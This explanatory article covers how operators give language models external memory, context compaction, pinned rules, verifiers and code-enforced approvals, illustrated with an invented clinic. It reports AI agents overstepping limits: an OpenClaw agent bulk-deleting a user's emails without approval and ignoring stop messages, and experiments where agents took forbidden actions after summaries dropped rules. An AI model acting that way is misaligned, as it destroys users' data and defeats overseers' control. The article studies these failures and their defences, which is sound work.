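# How operators make language models more reliable by adding external memory and verification

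## What a language model retains between calls, and what the operator has to supply

A large language model is a program that takes text and continues it. Its abilities and general knowledge are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sets during training. The developer then freezes the weights, so using the model does not change them, even after a million questions.

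Organisations that use language models surround them with software that keeps records, looks things up and checks results. The operator is the organisation that deploys the model and controls this software, such as a clinic, law firm, bank or software team. The developer trains the model, and the end user types the request. These distinctions matter in law as well as in engineering. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

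### What happens in one call

A call is a single request to a model. The operator's program, called the harness, first assembles all the text the model will work from: instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the new question. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added until the reply is complete. Each step uses the model's weights without changing them.

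Let θ stand for the model's weights and c for the context, meaning the text in the call. The model draws its reply y from a distribution p(y | c, θ). On the next call, it draws y′ from p(y′ | c′, θ), where c′ is the new context and θ is unchanged. The earlier exchange can affect the later one only if something has copied it into c′. Engineers call a model stateless in this sense. Lin adds that the term applies only to the weights during ordinary use, and that a product built around the model may retain a great deal.

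OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, programmers always send the full conversation history, and the earlier replies in it need not have come from the model. An operator can write an invented answer into the history, and the model will continue from it.

Both companies also offer to store the conversation for the operator. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request, while OpenAI's conversation objects can last longer. This saves the operator some programming, but it does not give the model a memory. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input again on every call, which makes sense only if the model has to process them again.

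The context window has a fixed maximum length, which limits how much text can go into a call. By OpenAI's definition, it has to hold the input, the model's intermediate reasoning and the reply. Several models have windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and two million is roughly 25 novels. Most patients' files would fit. Sending everything every time is still a poor substitute for memory, because it costs more with each call and models make more attention errors as the context grows. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) lists these errors among the main limits of working without a memory layer.

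### Three places where information can sit

Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory that people conflate in everyday talk about chatbots. Parametric memory is the lossy compression of the training data in the model's weights, which may encode, for example, that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Contextual memory is the text in the current call, which is unavailable to the next call unless the harness sends it again. External memory is everything stored outside the model, including logs, user profiles, databases and files. The operator can read, correct and delete individual entries in external memory, but they affect a reply only if the harness copies them into the context.

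When a commercial assistant appears to remember its user, it is normally using the third kind of memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Users can review, correct, and delete much of this material, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. Transformer explains that Anthropic's Claude works on the same principle, with chat information stored in a separate database that the model can consult.

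Conversations can change a model's weights only through a later training run. If the user of a personal ChatGPT account leaves the relevant setting on, OpenAI may use the chats, along with material from many other people, in such a run to improve its models. A clinic can't use this process to make Tuesday's allergy note available on Wednesday.

A clinic also can't simply switch on the consumer memory feature. OpenAI disables its improved memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. It warns customers not to enter protected health information when using the feature, because its privacy agreement with healthcare customers doesn't cover it. An operator in medicine therefore has to decide for itself what to store and how.

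### Reliability, and a patient with three visits

Reliability means correct results, repeated over many cases, with serious errors weighted more heavily than trivial ones. A model's replies are random draws, so one good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. An assistant that handles 99% of requests correctly will fail about twice a day in a clinic with 200 requests a day. Counting errors without weighting them can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose assistant A makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 requests, all of them wrong appointment times, while assistant B makes three such mistakes and twice prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. B is more accurate, at 99.5% against 98%, but if the clinic scores a clerical slip as 1 and a dangerous prescription as 100, A's total is 20 and B's is 203. The operator has to judge what the weights should be, preferably before seeing the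 results.

Reliability also depends on the whole arrangement in which the model is used. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but had the doctor and model assess each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis. Doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

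The running example is an invented clinic that uses a language model assistant to help its doctors with notes and prescriptions. In March, at a patient's first visit, a nurse records an allergy to penicillin. In June, the doctor cuts the patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, from 1,000 mg twice a day to 500 mg twice a day because the patient's kidneys are weakening. In September, the patient returns with a sinus infection and asks for an antibiotic and a renewal of the metformin. The weights of the model that drafts the September prescription contain nothing from the March or June visits.

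Three different things can now go wrong.

The allergy may be missing because nobody saved it or the harness failed to find it, and the assistant then proposes amoxicillin. Red Hat's engineers produced a harmless version of this failure. They asked an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) to choose a weather data service for a project called Beacon, then opened a new session and asked it to continue. With its default memory files, the agent had no record of the project. It had saved names and preferences during testing and could have saved the project details too, but it had not selected them. When the engineers added a program that extracted facts after every turn, the agent continued from where it had left off.

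A stored fact may be outdated. The store still holds the March dose of metformin, so the assistant renews it at 1,000 mg. Adding storage does not fix this and may make it worse. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on systems with lasting records, describes how an old summary can override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher and nothing marks it as expired.

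The model may also fail to use a fact that is in its context. For example, it may propose amoxicillin even when the context includes a correct, up-to-date record of the patient's allergy. Improving the memory store will not fix this kind of error.

An operator can tell these failures apart only by keeping the exact text of each call. If the September context did not contain the allergy, the operator can check the store to see whether the record was absent or the search missed it. If the context contained it, the fault lies in how the model used it.

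OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on how well it carries facts forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, its scores rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for accuracy over time. An assistant can fail the preference test either because it ignored a preference it had retrieved or because it never retrieved it. The gains are large for a consumer product, but the assistant still breaks stated constraints more than a quarter of the time, which is too often for a clinic.

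### The layers, in the order a request meets them

When the patient asks for the prescription in September, a fully equipped system would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. The harness opens the context with the clinic's standing rules. It puts these pinned instructions back word for word after every compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation by summarising or deleting older parts.
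2. It searches the memory store, a database or set of files outside the model, for records about this patient. It finds the allergy and two entries for metformin.
3. Rules for stale facts, meaning statements that were once true and no longer are, settle which metformin entry is current.
4. Reference retrieval adds passages from a trusted collection, such as the clinic's antibiotic guideline.
5. The model reads all this and drafts the prescription.
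6. A verifier tests the draft. It can be a second model, but a short program that compares the drug's class with the allergy list would already catch the amoxicillin.
7. Escalation passes the case to a doctor or pharmacist if a check fails or the case is unclear.
8. The harness writes new facts back to the store with their provenance: where each came from, when, and who confirmed it. A background job may later consolidate the records into shorter notes.

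Real systems skip or merge some of these steps, and many deal with stale facts when writing to the store instead of when reading from it. Red Hat's sample architecture has the same main steps of prompt assembly, model call, write-back and maintenance. It also keeps the agent's memories separate from the organisation's databases of record, which memory operations never modify. In the clinic, that rule would prevent a mistaken note by the assistant from overwriting the patient's medical record.

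### Native memory in late 2026

Much of this machinery exists because language models lack native memory, which is the ability to lastingly retain what happens during use in their weights or internal state, without outside software. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material changes the same weights that encode the old, and earlier abilities can collapse.

Google has the most developed line of research. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares current models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but form no new ones. Its method builds on Nested Learning, a framework Google published in November 2025 that assigns each block of weights an update frequency. In an ordinary model, attention adapts to every token but retains nothing after the context ends, while the feed-forward layers retain what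 they learned in training and never change afterwards. Hope, the prototype built on Nested Learning, adds a chain of blocks that update at different rates between these extremes, so that fast blocks hold recent material and slow ones hold what should last.

The sleep framework adds a schedule. During its "wake" phase, the model takes in text. During "sleep", it activates unused parameters in the slower blocks and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. It then generates practice material about the new knowledge and trains on it, a stage called dreaming. In one test, the model absorbed a single passage and then answered questions about it without the text in view. It got 48.9% right, compared with 35.7% without dreaming and 31.9% for a model that had never seen the passage. The model did learn from the passage, but its accuracy was far below what a clinic needs. The questions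 come from SQuAD, a dataset whose answers appear word for word in the passages, so a store that returned the right passage would have supplied the model with the text of every answer.

Other groups update the model itself during use. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that lets deployed agents keep learning from a stream of situations, each of which they can meet only once. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and let it edit them by reasoning alone, without any training procedure. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems by 6.6 points. In five of the first eight sessions with a built-in check, the model withdrew its edit. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 4-billion-parameter version withdrew all its edits, and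 the 9-billion-parameter version submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The successful edits reduced a fault in which answers ran on until they hit the length limit, but the experiment did not test whether the model could store a new fact this way.

No widely deployed model is known to have native memory. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, still describes deployed models as "largely static", and analysts at S&P Global note that most deployed systems do not update their weights while answering. Writer may be a minor exception. Radical Ventures, an investment firm that has funded the company, says it sells models that periodically fold short-term insights into their weights. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Laboratory results have moved in that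 direction, but the interfaces operators use have not yet changed.

Some researchers expect native memory to make the outside layers unnecessary. Fan and colleagues foresee models that keep upgrading themselves for life with "no harness or prompt engineering". This view reflects a reasonable complaint that outside stores degrade over time. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how stale documents come to dominate the search results and poor entries accumulate until the store mostly adds noise. A model that absorbed experience properly might also apply a lesson where a search would not have found the relevant note.

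There is also a case for keeping a model's weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart of IBM sees promise in models that "learn with you", but he also says, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." An operator who tests a fixed model in March can rely on the result in June, as long as the developer has not swapped the version. If the weights changed every night, the test would be out of date the next day. Memory in the weights is also harder to audit. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, describes outside stores as explicit, inspectable and updateable, and memory in the weights as harder to inspect and edit. A pharmacist can open a record to see who entered the June dose, but can't find that out by looking at the weights.

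For work like the clinic's, the evidence currently favours the second view. Much depends on whether a model's weights can store one patient's dose exactly, and whether that dose can be corrected the same day and deleted on request. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested something close to the first of these with Synapse, a method that trains models on articles about invented future events. Llama 3.1 reached 73.7% accuracy on questions about those events with Synapse, compared with 63.3% with one of the best rival methods, but the updated models sometimes reproduced exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, less well, Inc. Russia reported. Searching an outside database still worked better for exact figures, which include drug doses, and the researchers favour combining the two methods.

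However, the inspectable store is only an advantage if someone builds the tools to use it. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any way to roll back a bad record or its effects. Better native memory would mainly help with missing and outdated facts. A model that had the penicillin allergy in its weights could still draft a prescription that conflicts with it, so the clinic would want the allergy check and the pharmacist either way.

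## Keeping instructions and progress in view during long tasks

In the clinic example, the assistant could lose track of the allergy between visits months apart, but it can also lose information within a single afternoon during a long job. Suppose the doctor asks it to prepare 300 prescription renewals and to send nothing to the pharmacy until the doctor has approved the list. For each patient, the assistant opens the record, reads the latest lab results and writes a draft. Each step adds text to the context window, which may be nearly full by the hundredth patient. The harness then has to remove something, and it may remove the doctor's instruction, which is among the oldest text.

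### How compaction works

Most harnesses deal with this by compaction. A typical cycle has five steps.

1. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual setting at 90–95% of the window, but defaults vary. Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant from Nous Research, starts at 50%. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens for Claude models on Amazon's cloud.
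2. The harness asks a model to summarise the work so far. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used asks what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. It also asks for technical decisions and for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".
3. The harness sets aside the text it will keep word for word. This normally includes the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the operator places at the top of every call, and often the latest turns. Hermes Agent protects at least the last 20 messages.
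4. It builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary, any turns it kept and an instruction to continue.
5. When the context fills up again, the harness repeats the process, and the old summary becomes part of the text to summarise.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write repeated summarisation as Sₜ = C(Sₜ₋₁, Δₜ), where Sₜ is the new summary, Sₜ₋₁ the previous one, Δₜ everything that has happened since, and C the summarising model. If the first summary omits the doctor's instruction, the second can include it only if the doctor has repeated it or the assistant has read it again somewhere.

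According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, operators can choose when to compact, keep recent turns, and write their own summary prompt if the default drops something they need. Their prompt replaces the default entirely, so it has to ask for the rules. OpenAI returns the summary as an encrypted item that people can't read, so a clinic couldn't check whether the doctor's instruction was still there. According to the documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use this service, OpenAI also chooses which original messages to keep and may not keep all of the user's.

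Salle and colleagues compared five variants of compaction, all in the open-source coding agent OpenCode. They used three kinds of long task: reproducing machine learning papers (PaperBench), rebuilding command-line programs from a working copy and its documentation (ProgramBench), and training small language models within ten hours (PostTrainBench). They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini's context grew so slowly that it rarely needed compaction, so the useful results come from the other three. The table gives PaperBench scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with compaction at 160,000 tokens.

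| Variant | What happens to the older text | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary (the default) | The model doing the task summarises it | GPT-5.4: 0.59; GPT-5.3-Codex: 0.38 |
| Clearing old tool outputs | The harness replaces them with a placeholder, and a self-summary covers the rest | Close to the default for all models |
| Saving the full history | The harness also writes it to a file, and the summary gives the location | GPT-5.3-Codex falls to about 0.24; the others stay close to the default |
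| Dropping earlier reasoning | The harness deletes the model's reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43; the others hold |
| Smaller summariser | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | GPT-5.4 falls to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18; Opus 4.6 holds |

No variant beat the default. Surprisingly, saving the full history did not help, even though the file contains every word that the summary left out. One likely reason is that an agent won't search the file without some sign that something is missing. The PaperBench results cover only three papers with two runs each, so small differences mean little. The larger drops suggest that saving money on the summariser is risky, because Haiku's summaries worked for one model but badly hurt two others.

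### What the summaries leave out

Compaction mostly did not lower task scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, and GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on PaperBench when compaction began earlier, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

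The summaries preserved the rules much less well. ProgramBench forbids agents to copy the reference program or use the internet, and requires them to write an original implementation. These three rules appear once, in the first message. Salle and colleagues had a judge model read each summary and count the missing rules. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first summary, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, although the summary prompt asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The GPT models also compacted far more often than Opus, so they account for most of the later summaries, which probably explains part of the rise in missing rules.

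To see what happens when a person steers the work, the researchers took 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' conversations with coding agents. They extracted 269 constraints users had stated before a compaction and looked for each one in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They lost 6.2% of feature requests, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

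According to Salle and colleagues, scores stay steady while rules go missing because of what is saved on disk. In all three benchmarks the goal is fixed and the agent's work is saved as it goes. After a compaction the agent can reopen its source code, run the program and work out what remains to be done. But the rule against using the internet isn't in those files, and losing it has little effect on the score when a benchmark grades only the finished program. In the clinic, the assistant could count the drafts in the folder and carry on with patient 101, but the folder would not contain the instruction to wait for approval.

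Summarising an agent's context can lose even some of its progress. Min and colleagues tested agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where an agent can look up any earlier fact again. They gave the agents very small contexts, of 16,000 tokens or less, and restarted them from the same point with and without the latest summary. After a summary, the agents made on average about 0.11 more blocked or failed actions on their first step, and then repeated more of the calls they had already made. Smaller contexts also made results less consistent, with more tasks solved in only one of two runs. At all but the smallest size, deleting the oldest turns worked as well as summarising them. These results give operators a good reason to keep the latest turns word for word.

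### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. The ProgramBench runs can't show whether agents break missing rules, because the cheating in those runs began before the first compaction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, described a case in which compaction apparently lost an instruction (quoted in Willison, 2026). Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until told to. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Within three minutes, Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone, without effect, and then ran to the computer to stop it. Yue believed that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. This is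 one user's explanation, and it would not explain why the agent kept going after the stop messages, which arrived after the compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced this situation in an experiment. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b the same kind of instruction and a simulated inbox, compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue". Over 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent violated it in two of them (8%). The summary omitted the instruction in the other 75, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of them (37%).

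Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern across seven models from different developers. Each test episode gives the model an organisation's rule, then a stretch of ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. For example, a user asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer when the company forbids external email. A program then checks what the agent tried to do. The study ran 1,323 episodes, 27 for each model in each condition. With the rule visible in the full context, no model broke it. After a single compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen gave the models no rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

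The violations happened because the summaries had left out the rule. Three judge models checked whether the summaries in 81 of the compaction episodes still contained it. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 40% of the 63 where the summary did not. When Chen removed the rule from GLM-5.1's summaries, the model's violation rate rose to 60%, and when Chen put the rule back, the rate returned to zero. GLM-5.1 also broke the rule in 53% of episodes when DeepSeek had written the summary, compared with 7% when GLM-5.1 had written it.

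Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training, so they often refuse requests that would violate them, even without a reminder. A clinic's rule about who approves renewals is much closer to a company policy than to a general safety norm.

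Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, which partly explains the 30%. Violations fell from 28% when summaries were limited to 15 words to 7% when the limit was 300. But they rose to 78% after four rounds of compaction, and a long job can easily have that many.

It is harder to say how often ordinary summaries lose a rule. The methods Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, far below the 81% in the SWE-chat sessions. Many of their test contexts combined separate conversations, more than 100 at a time for ordinary chat, and a summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date. They also used mostly small or open models. But when they tested 126 constraints from real software issues, together with the work that followed, no method kept more than 28.6%. Operators can't assume that their own rates resemble either set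 of results, so they should count the rules their own summaries lose.

### Pinned instructions, progress files and checks on the summary

Violations start when the rule leaves the context, so the obvious remedy is to pin it, which means the harness reinserts it after each compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning eliminated violations for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was in the context but not pinned. A larger run of 270 episodes also had no violations, which puts the true rate below about 1.4% with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for forbidden emails, but a clinic that sends hundreds of prescriptions a day would want a tighter bound.

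Rules that an operator knows in advance can go in the system prompt, which harnesses usually preserve, and Chen found no loss there. The doctor's instruction is harder to protect because it arrives mid-conversation, so someone or something has to recognise it as a rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for this. It reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the harness appends to each summary. This kept 90–95% of the constraints, and the share of test questions that the main model answered in line with them rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summariser to pay special attention to constraints also helped, but on ordinary chat it still kept fewer than 40%. The separate list misses perhaps one rule in ten. A clinic could avoid that by giving doctors a box for standing instructions, with a way to remove any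 that no longer apply.

Restating the rule does not always prevent violations. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In the session they describe in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, which would conflict with a restated rule.

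A task-state file can preserve both the task description and the progress made so far. The agent updates the file as it works, and the harness or the agent reloads it after each compaction. The clinic's file might state the job in the doctor's own words and then list each patient as drafted, waiting for a lab result or needing the doctor's attention. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that an engineer can build a basic version in an evening with a short script and a structured text file. The UK AI Security Institute's test software warns the model to save its notes before compaction begins, according to the institute's *Compaction*. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's own system, the harness saves the old context as a file that the agent can reopen.

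Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled, and compaction did not fix this. Anthropic's engineers instead restarted the agent with an empty context and a hand-off file. This solved the problem, but it took more time and tokens, and the new agent starts with only what the file contains.

Another approach is to test the summary before the agent depends on it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) lets the agent continue with its original context while another call writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans that those steps relied on, and the system repairs it before use if it does not. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, this raised the success rate on software bugs by up to 8.8 percentage points, from 20.4% to 29.2%, and the smallest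 gain in any test was 1.3 points. Runs also finished 11–40% faster because the agent did not have to wait for summaries. When the researchers removed the judge but still had summaries written in parallel, most of the speed gain remained but the accuracy gain disappeared.

*Slipstream* suits facts the agent needs soon. About 90% of the compaction failures in its tests were omissions, and most of them showed up within three steps. The doctor's instruction would matter only after the last draft, perhaps 200 patients later, so the judge would be unlikely to detect the omission from the next few steps. The tests also used fairly small models and, for the software bugs, compacted at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Larger models with longer contexts may gain less.

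### Would a longer context window solve the problem?

A larger context window can prevent the loss caused by compaction, because a job that fits in the window loses nothing to summaries. In Salle and colleagues' tests, raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens cut the average number of compactions for GPT-5.4 from about 15 per run to 2. Many jobs fit in windows of a million tokens or more.

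Models use long contexts less well than short ones. *Slipstream* cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues that measured accuracy losses of 14–85% as inputs grew, even though they still contained all the relevant information. In *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of reasoning over large document collections, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 with 128,000 tokens and 50.7 with a million. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 points, though one model lost nothing.

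Newer models handle long inputs better, but their performance still declines as inputs grow. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Some fell sharply beyond 128,000 tokens, while others lost 5–15 points between 128,000 and a million. Question difficulty also matters. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did quite well on several tasks at around 128,000 tokens, but dropped steeply as the questions became harder. None of these tests covers the models released this autumn, which may lose less. Anthropic's current documentation still gives declining response quality in long conversations as a reason to compact them.

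These studies mostly measure whether a model can find and combine information, not whether it obeys a rule it read 300 pages earlier. Chen's agents always obeyed a visible rule, but their contexts were short. The one long context Chen reports without compaction had about 5,900 tokens. Chen also cites a 2026 study by Gamage, which found that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even without compaction. A longer window helps by making compaction rarer, but it does not guarantee that an instruction from the start of the job will still guide the last step.

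### A separate agent that gives reminders

Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) address this remaining problem in *Remember When It Matters*. They describe agents that read a requirement early in a task and later violate it while fixing something else, sometimes with the requirement still in the context. Their solution is a second model that reminds the main agent. At every step, the second model reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes. It updates the notes, which cover its assessment of progress, stable facts, and earlier attempts and their results. Then it either adds a short reminder to the main agent's next call or adds nothing.

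In one test, the main agent played an airline's customer service assistant. A customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed a regular member. The agent paid compensation based on the claim when it had no reminders, but with reminders it received a prompt to rely on the verified record.

The reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer service tasks, and from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 command-line tasks. The stronger Opus 4.6 gained 2.5 points on the customer service tasks and 2.4 points, or two tasks, on the command-line set. Opus 4.6 wrote all the reminders, so some of Sonnet's improvement may come from having a better model review its work.

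Giving reminders selectively worked about as well as giving one at every step. In one comparison on the customer service tasks, the selective version scored 61.2% and the every-step version scored 61.5%. Showing the main agent all the notes at every step did worse, at 58.6%. Some reminders presented guesses with too much confidence or prompted needless checks. The method is also expensive because the second model runs at every step, and using a 27-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for the job made results slightly worse. An operator could start with something cheaper, such as a fixed reminder just before any action that is hard to undo.

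### Enforcing the rule in code

All these methods put text in front of a model and rely on the model to follow it. The inbox experiment makes it possible to separate the two ways in which that can fail:

P(violation) = P(rule lost) × P(violation | lost) + P(rule kept) × P(violation | kept)

With the figures above, this is 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.08, or about 0.30. Pinning can remove the first term, but the second remains as long as the model can act against the text.

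A rule in code removes that freedom. In the clinic, the program that sends prescriptions to the pharmacy could refuse any request without an approval token, a random code that works only once. When the doctor reviews the list and clicks "approve", the harness creates a token for those exact drafts and passes it to the sending program. The model never sees the token and can't produce one. If a summary drops the doctor's instruction and the assistant tries to send the drafts, the program returns an error and doesn't send them. The check works no matter how many compactions have happened or which model wrote the summary.

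In Chen's experiment, a program counted violations by checking each tool call for breaches such as an address outside the company or a purchase above the limit. An operator could run much the same program before each call takes effect and block any that break a policy. A few lines of code could enforce several of the policies that models broke most often after compaction.

The check has to cover every route to the action. Screenshots show that Yue's agent was running commands directly on a computer, so a confirmation step in one "delete email" tool would not have stopped it from deleting messages another way. It is safer to put the check on the account itself. The agent's login could let it read and label emails but not delete them, while a separate program holds the permission to delete. A stop button should likewise cut off the agent's access instead of sending it another message.

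Code can only enforce instructions that a program can test. It can enforce many instructions about what to leave alone, because the operator can make a file read-only or withhold a permission. Instructions about how to work are often harder to enforce. A program can confirm that the assistant opened the kidney results before it wrote a dose, but not that it considered them properly. For instructions like this, the clinic still has to rely on pinned text and later checks of the drafts.

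## Building a memory store: what is written, who may write, and how it is found

Pinned rules and progress files can carry a job through one afternoon. A memory store has to keep the patient's penicillin allergy on record from March to September, through thousands of unrelated calls, and then supply it to the one call that drafts an antibiotic. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit as a change from recall to recognition. The harness puts the fact in the context, so the model doesn't have to produce it from its weights. But this works only if the harness finds the fact, and the record of the allergy can be lost at eight points before it reaches the model.

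### One allergy, eight steps

The first five steps happen in March, when the nurse records the allergy, and the last three in September.

1. Selection. The harness, or a model it calls, decides what from the visit is worth keeping. Red Hat's agent, which saved names and preferences but not the project it was working on, failed here.
2. Extraction. A model turns the conversation into a short record. "Came out in hives on penicillin, about 2019" might become "allergic to penicillin", which loses the reaction and the year. If the patient was talking about a daughter, the record may name the wrong person.
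3. Permission. The store checks whether this writer may create this kind of record. Without the check, a guess by the assistant has the same standing as the nurse's statement.
4. Storage. The store saves the record under the patient's identifier. A wrong identifier puts the allergy in someone else's file.
5. Indexing. The store updates the structure it uses for searching. Some stores do this in batches, and until the batch runs, no search can find the record.
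6. Search. In September, the harness turns the doctor's request into a query and collects candidate records. "Antibiotic for sinus infection" has no word in common with the allergy record.
7. Ranking. The store sorts the candidates by estimated relevance and keeps the top few, often five. The allergy may come sixth.
8. Insertion. The harness copies the chosen records into the context. If it strips their labels to save space, "penicillin: hives" could look like a line from an old list of prescriptions.

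Even if each of the eight steps worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the allergy would reach the September prompt in only about 92% of cases (0.99⁸).

In *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined failures by three memory systems on medical questions. In roughly 40% of the failures they inspected, the search did not return the key fact. In another 20%, the model used a version of a fact from the wrong date. In 18%, the answer ignored something specific to the patient, such as an allergy. In the remaining 22%, the model had relevant evidence but reasoned badly from it or left out a link in a causal explanation. The 40% may include facts that were never saved to the store.

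### Five designs for the store

The simplest store is a raw transcript. The harness appends every conversation to a file and later either sends the model the whole file or searches it. This loses nothing, but the file keeps growing.

The most common alternative is a set of extracted facts in a vector index. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and has learned to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The store compares the query's vector q with each record's vector m by cosine similarity:

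sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Suppose the query about a sinus infection scores 0.74 against last winter's sinusitis note, between 0.55 and 0.70 against four notes about colds and headaches, and 0.41 against the allergy record. These scores are reasonable, but a search that returns the five most similar records leaves out the allergy, which matters most.

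The standard keyword search method, BM25, scores records by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It reliably finds records containing "penicillin" when the query contains that word, but it can't link the word to "amoxicillin", which is a type of penicillin.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and "amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin." If amoxicillin is proposed, a program can follow these two links from the drug to the allergy. But a model usually has to extract the links from ordinary text, and a person or program has to keep them consistent.

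A keyed table has fixed fields and looks up records by exact identifier. A query for patient 4471's allergies returns every recorded allergy, unranked. The table can't store a fact that fits none of its fields, and an empty field is ambiguous unless the table distinguishes "no known allergies" from "nobody asked".

In the fifth design, the model edits its own files. Letta, a memory system that grew out of a research project called MemGPT, keeps a small block of text permanently in the prompt and a larger archive outside it. The model can call tools to change the block and search the archive. It can see an allergy recorded in the block without searching for it, but it can also overwrite that record.

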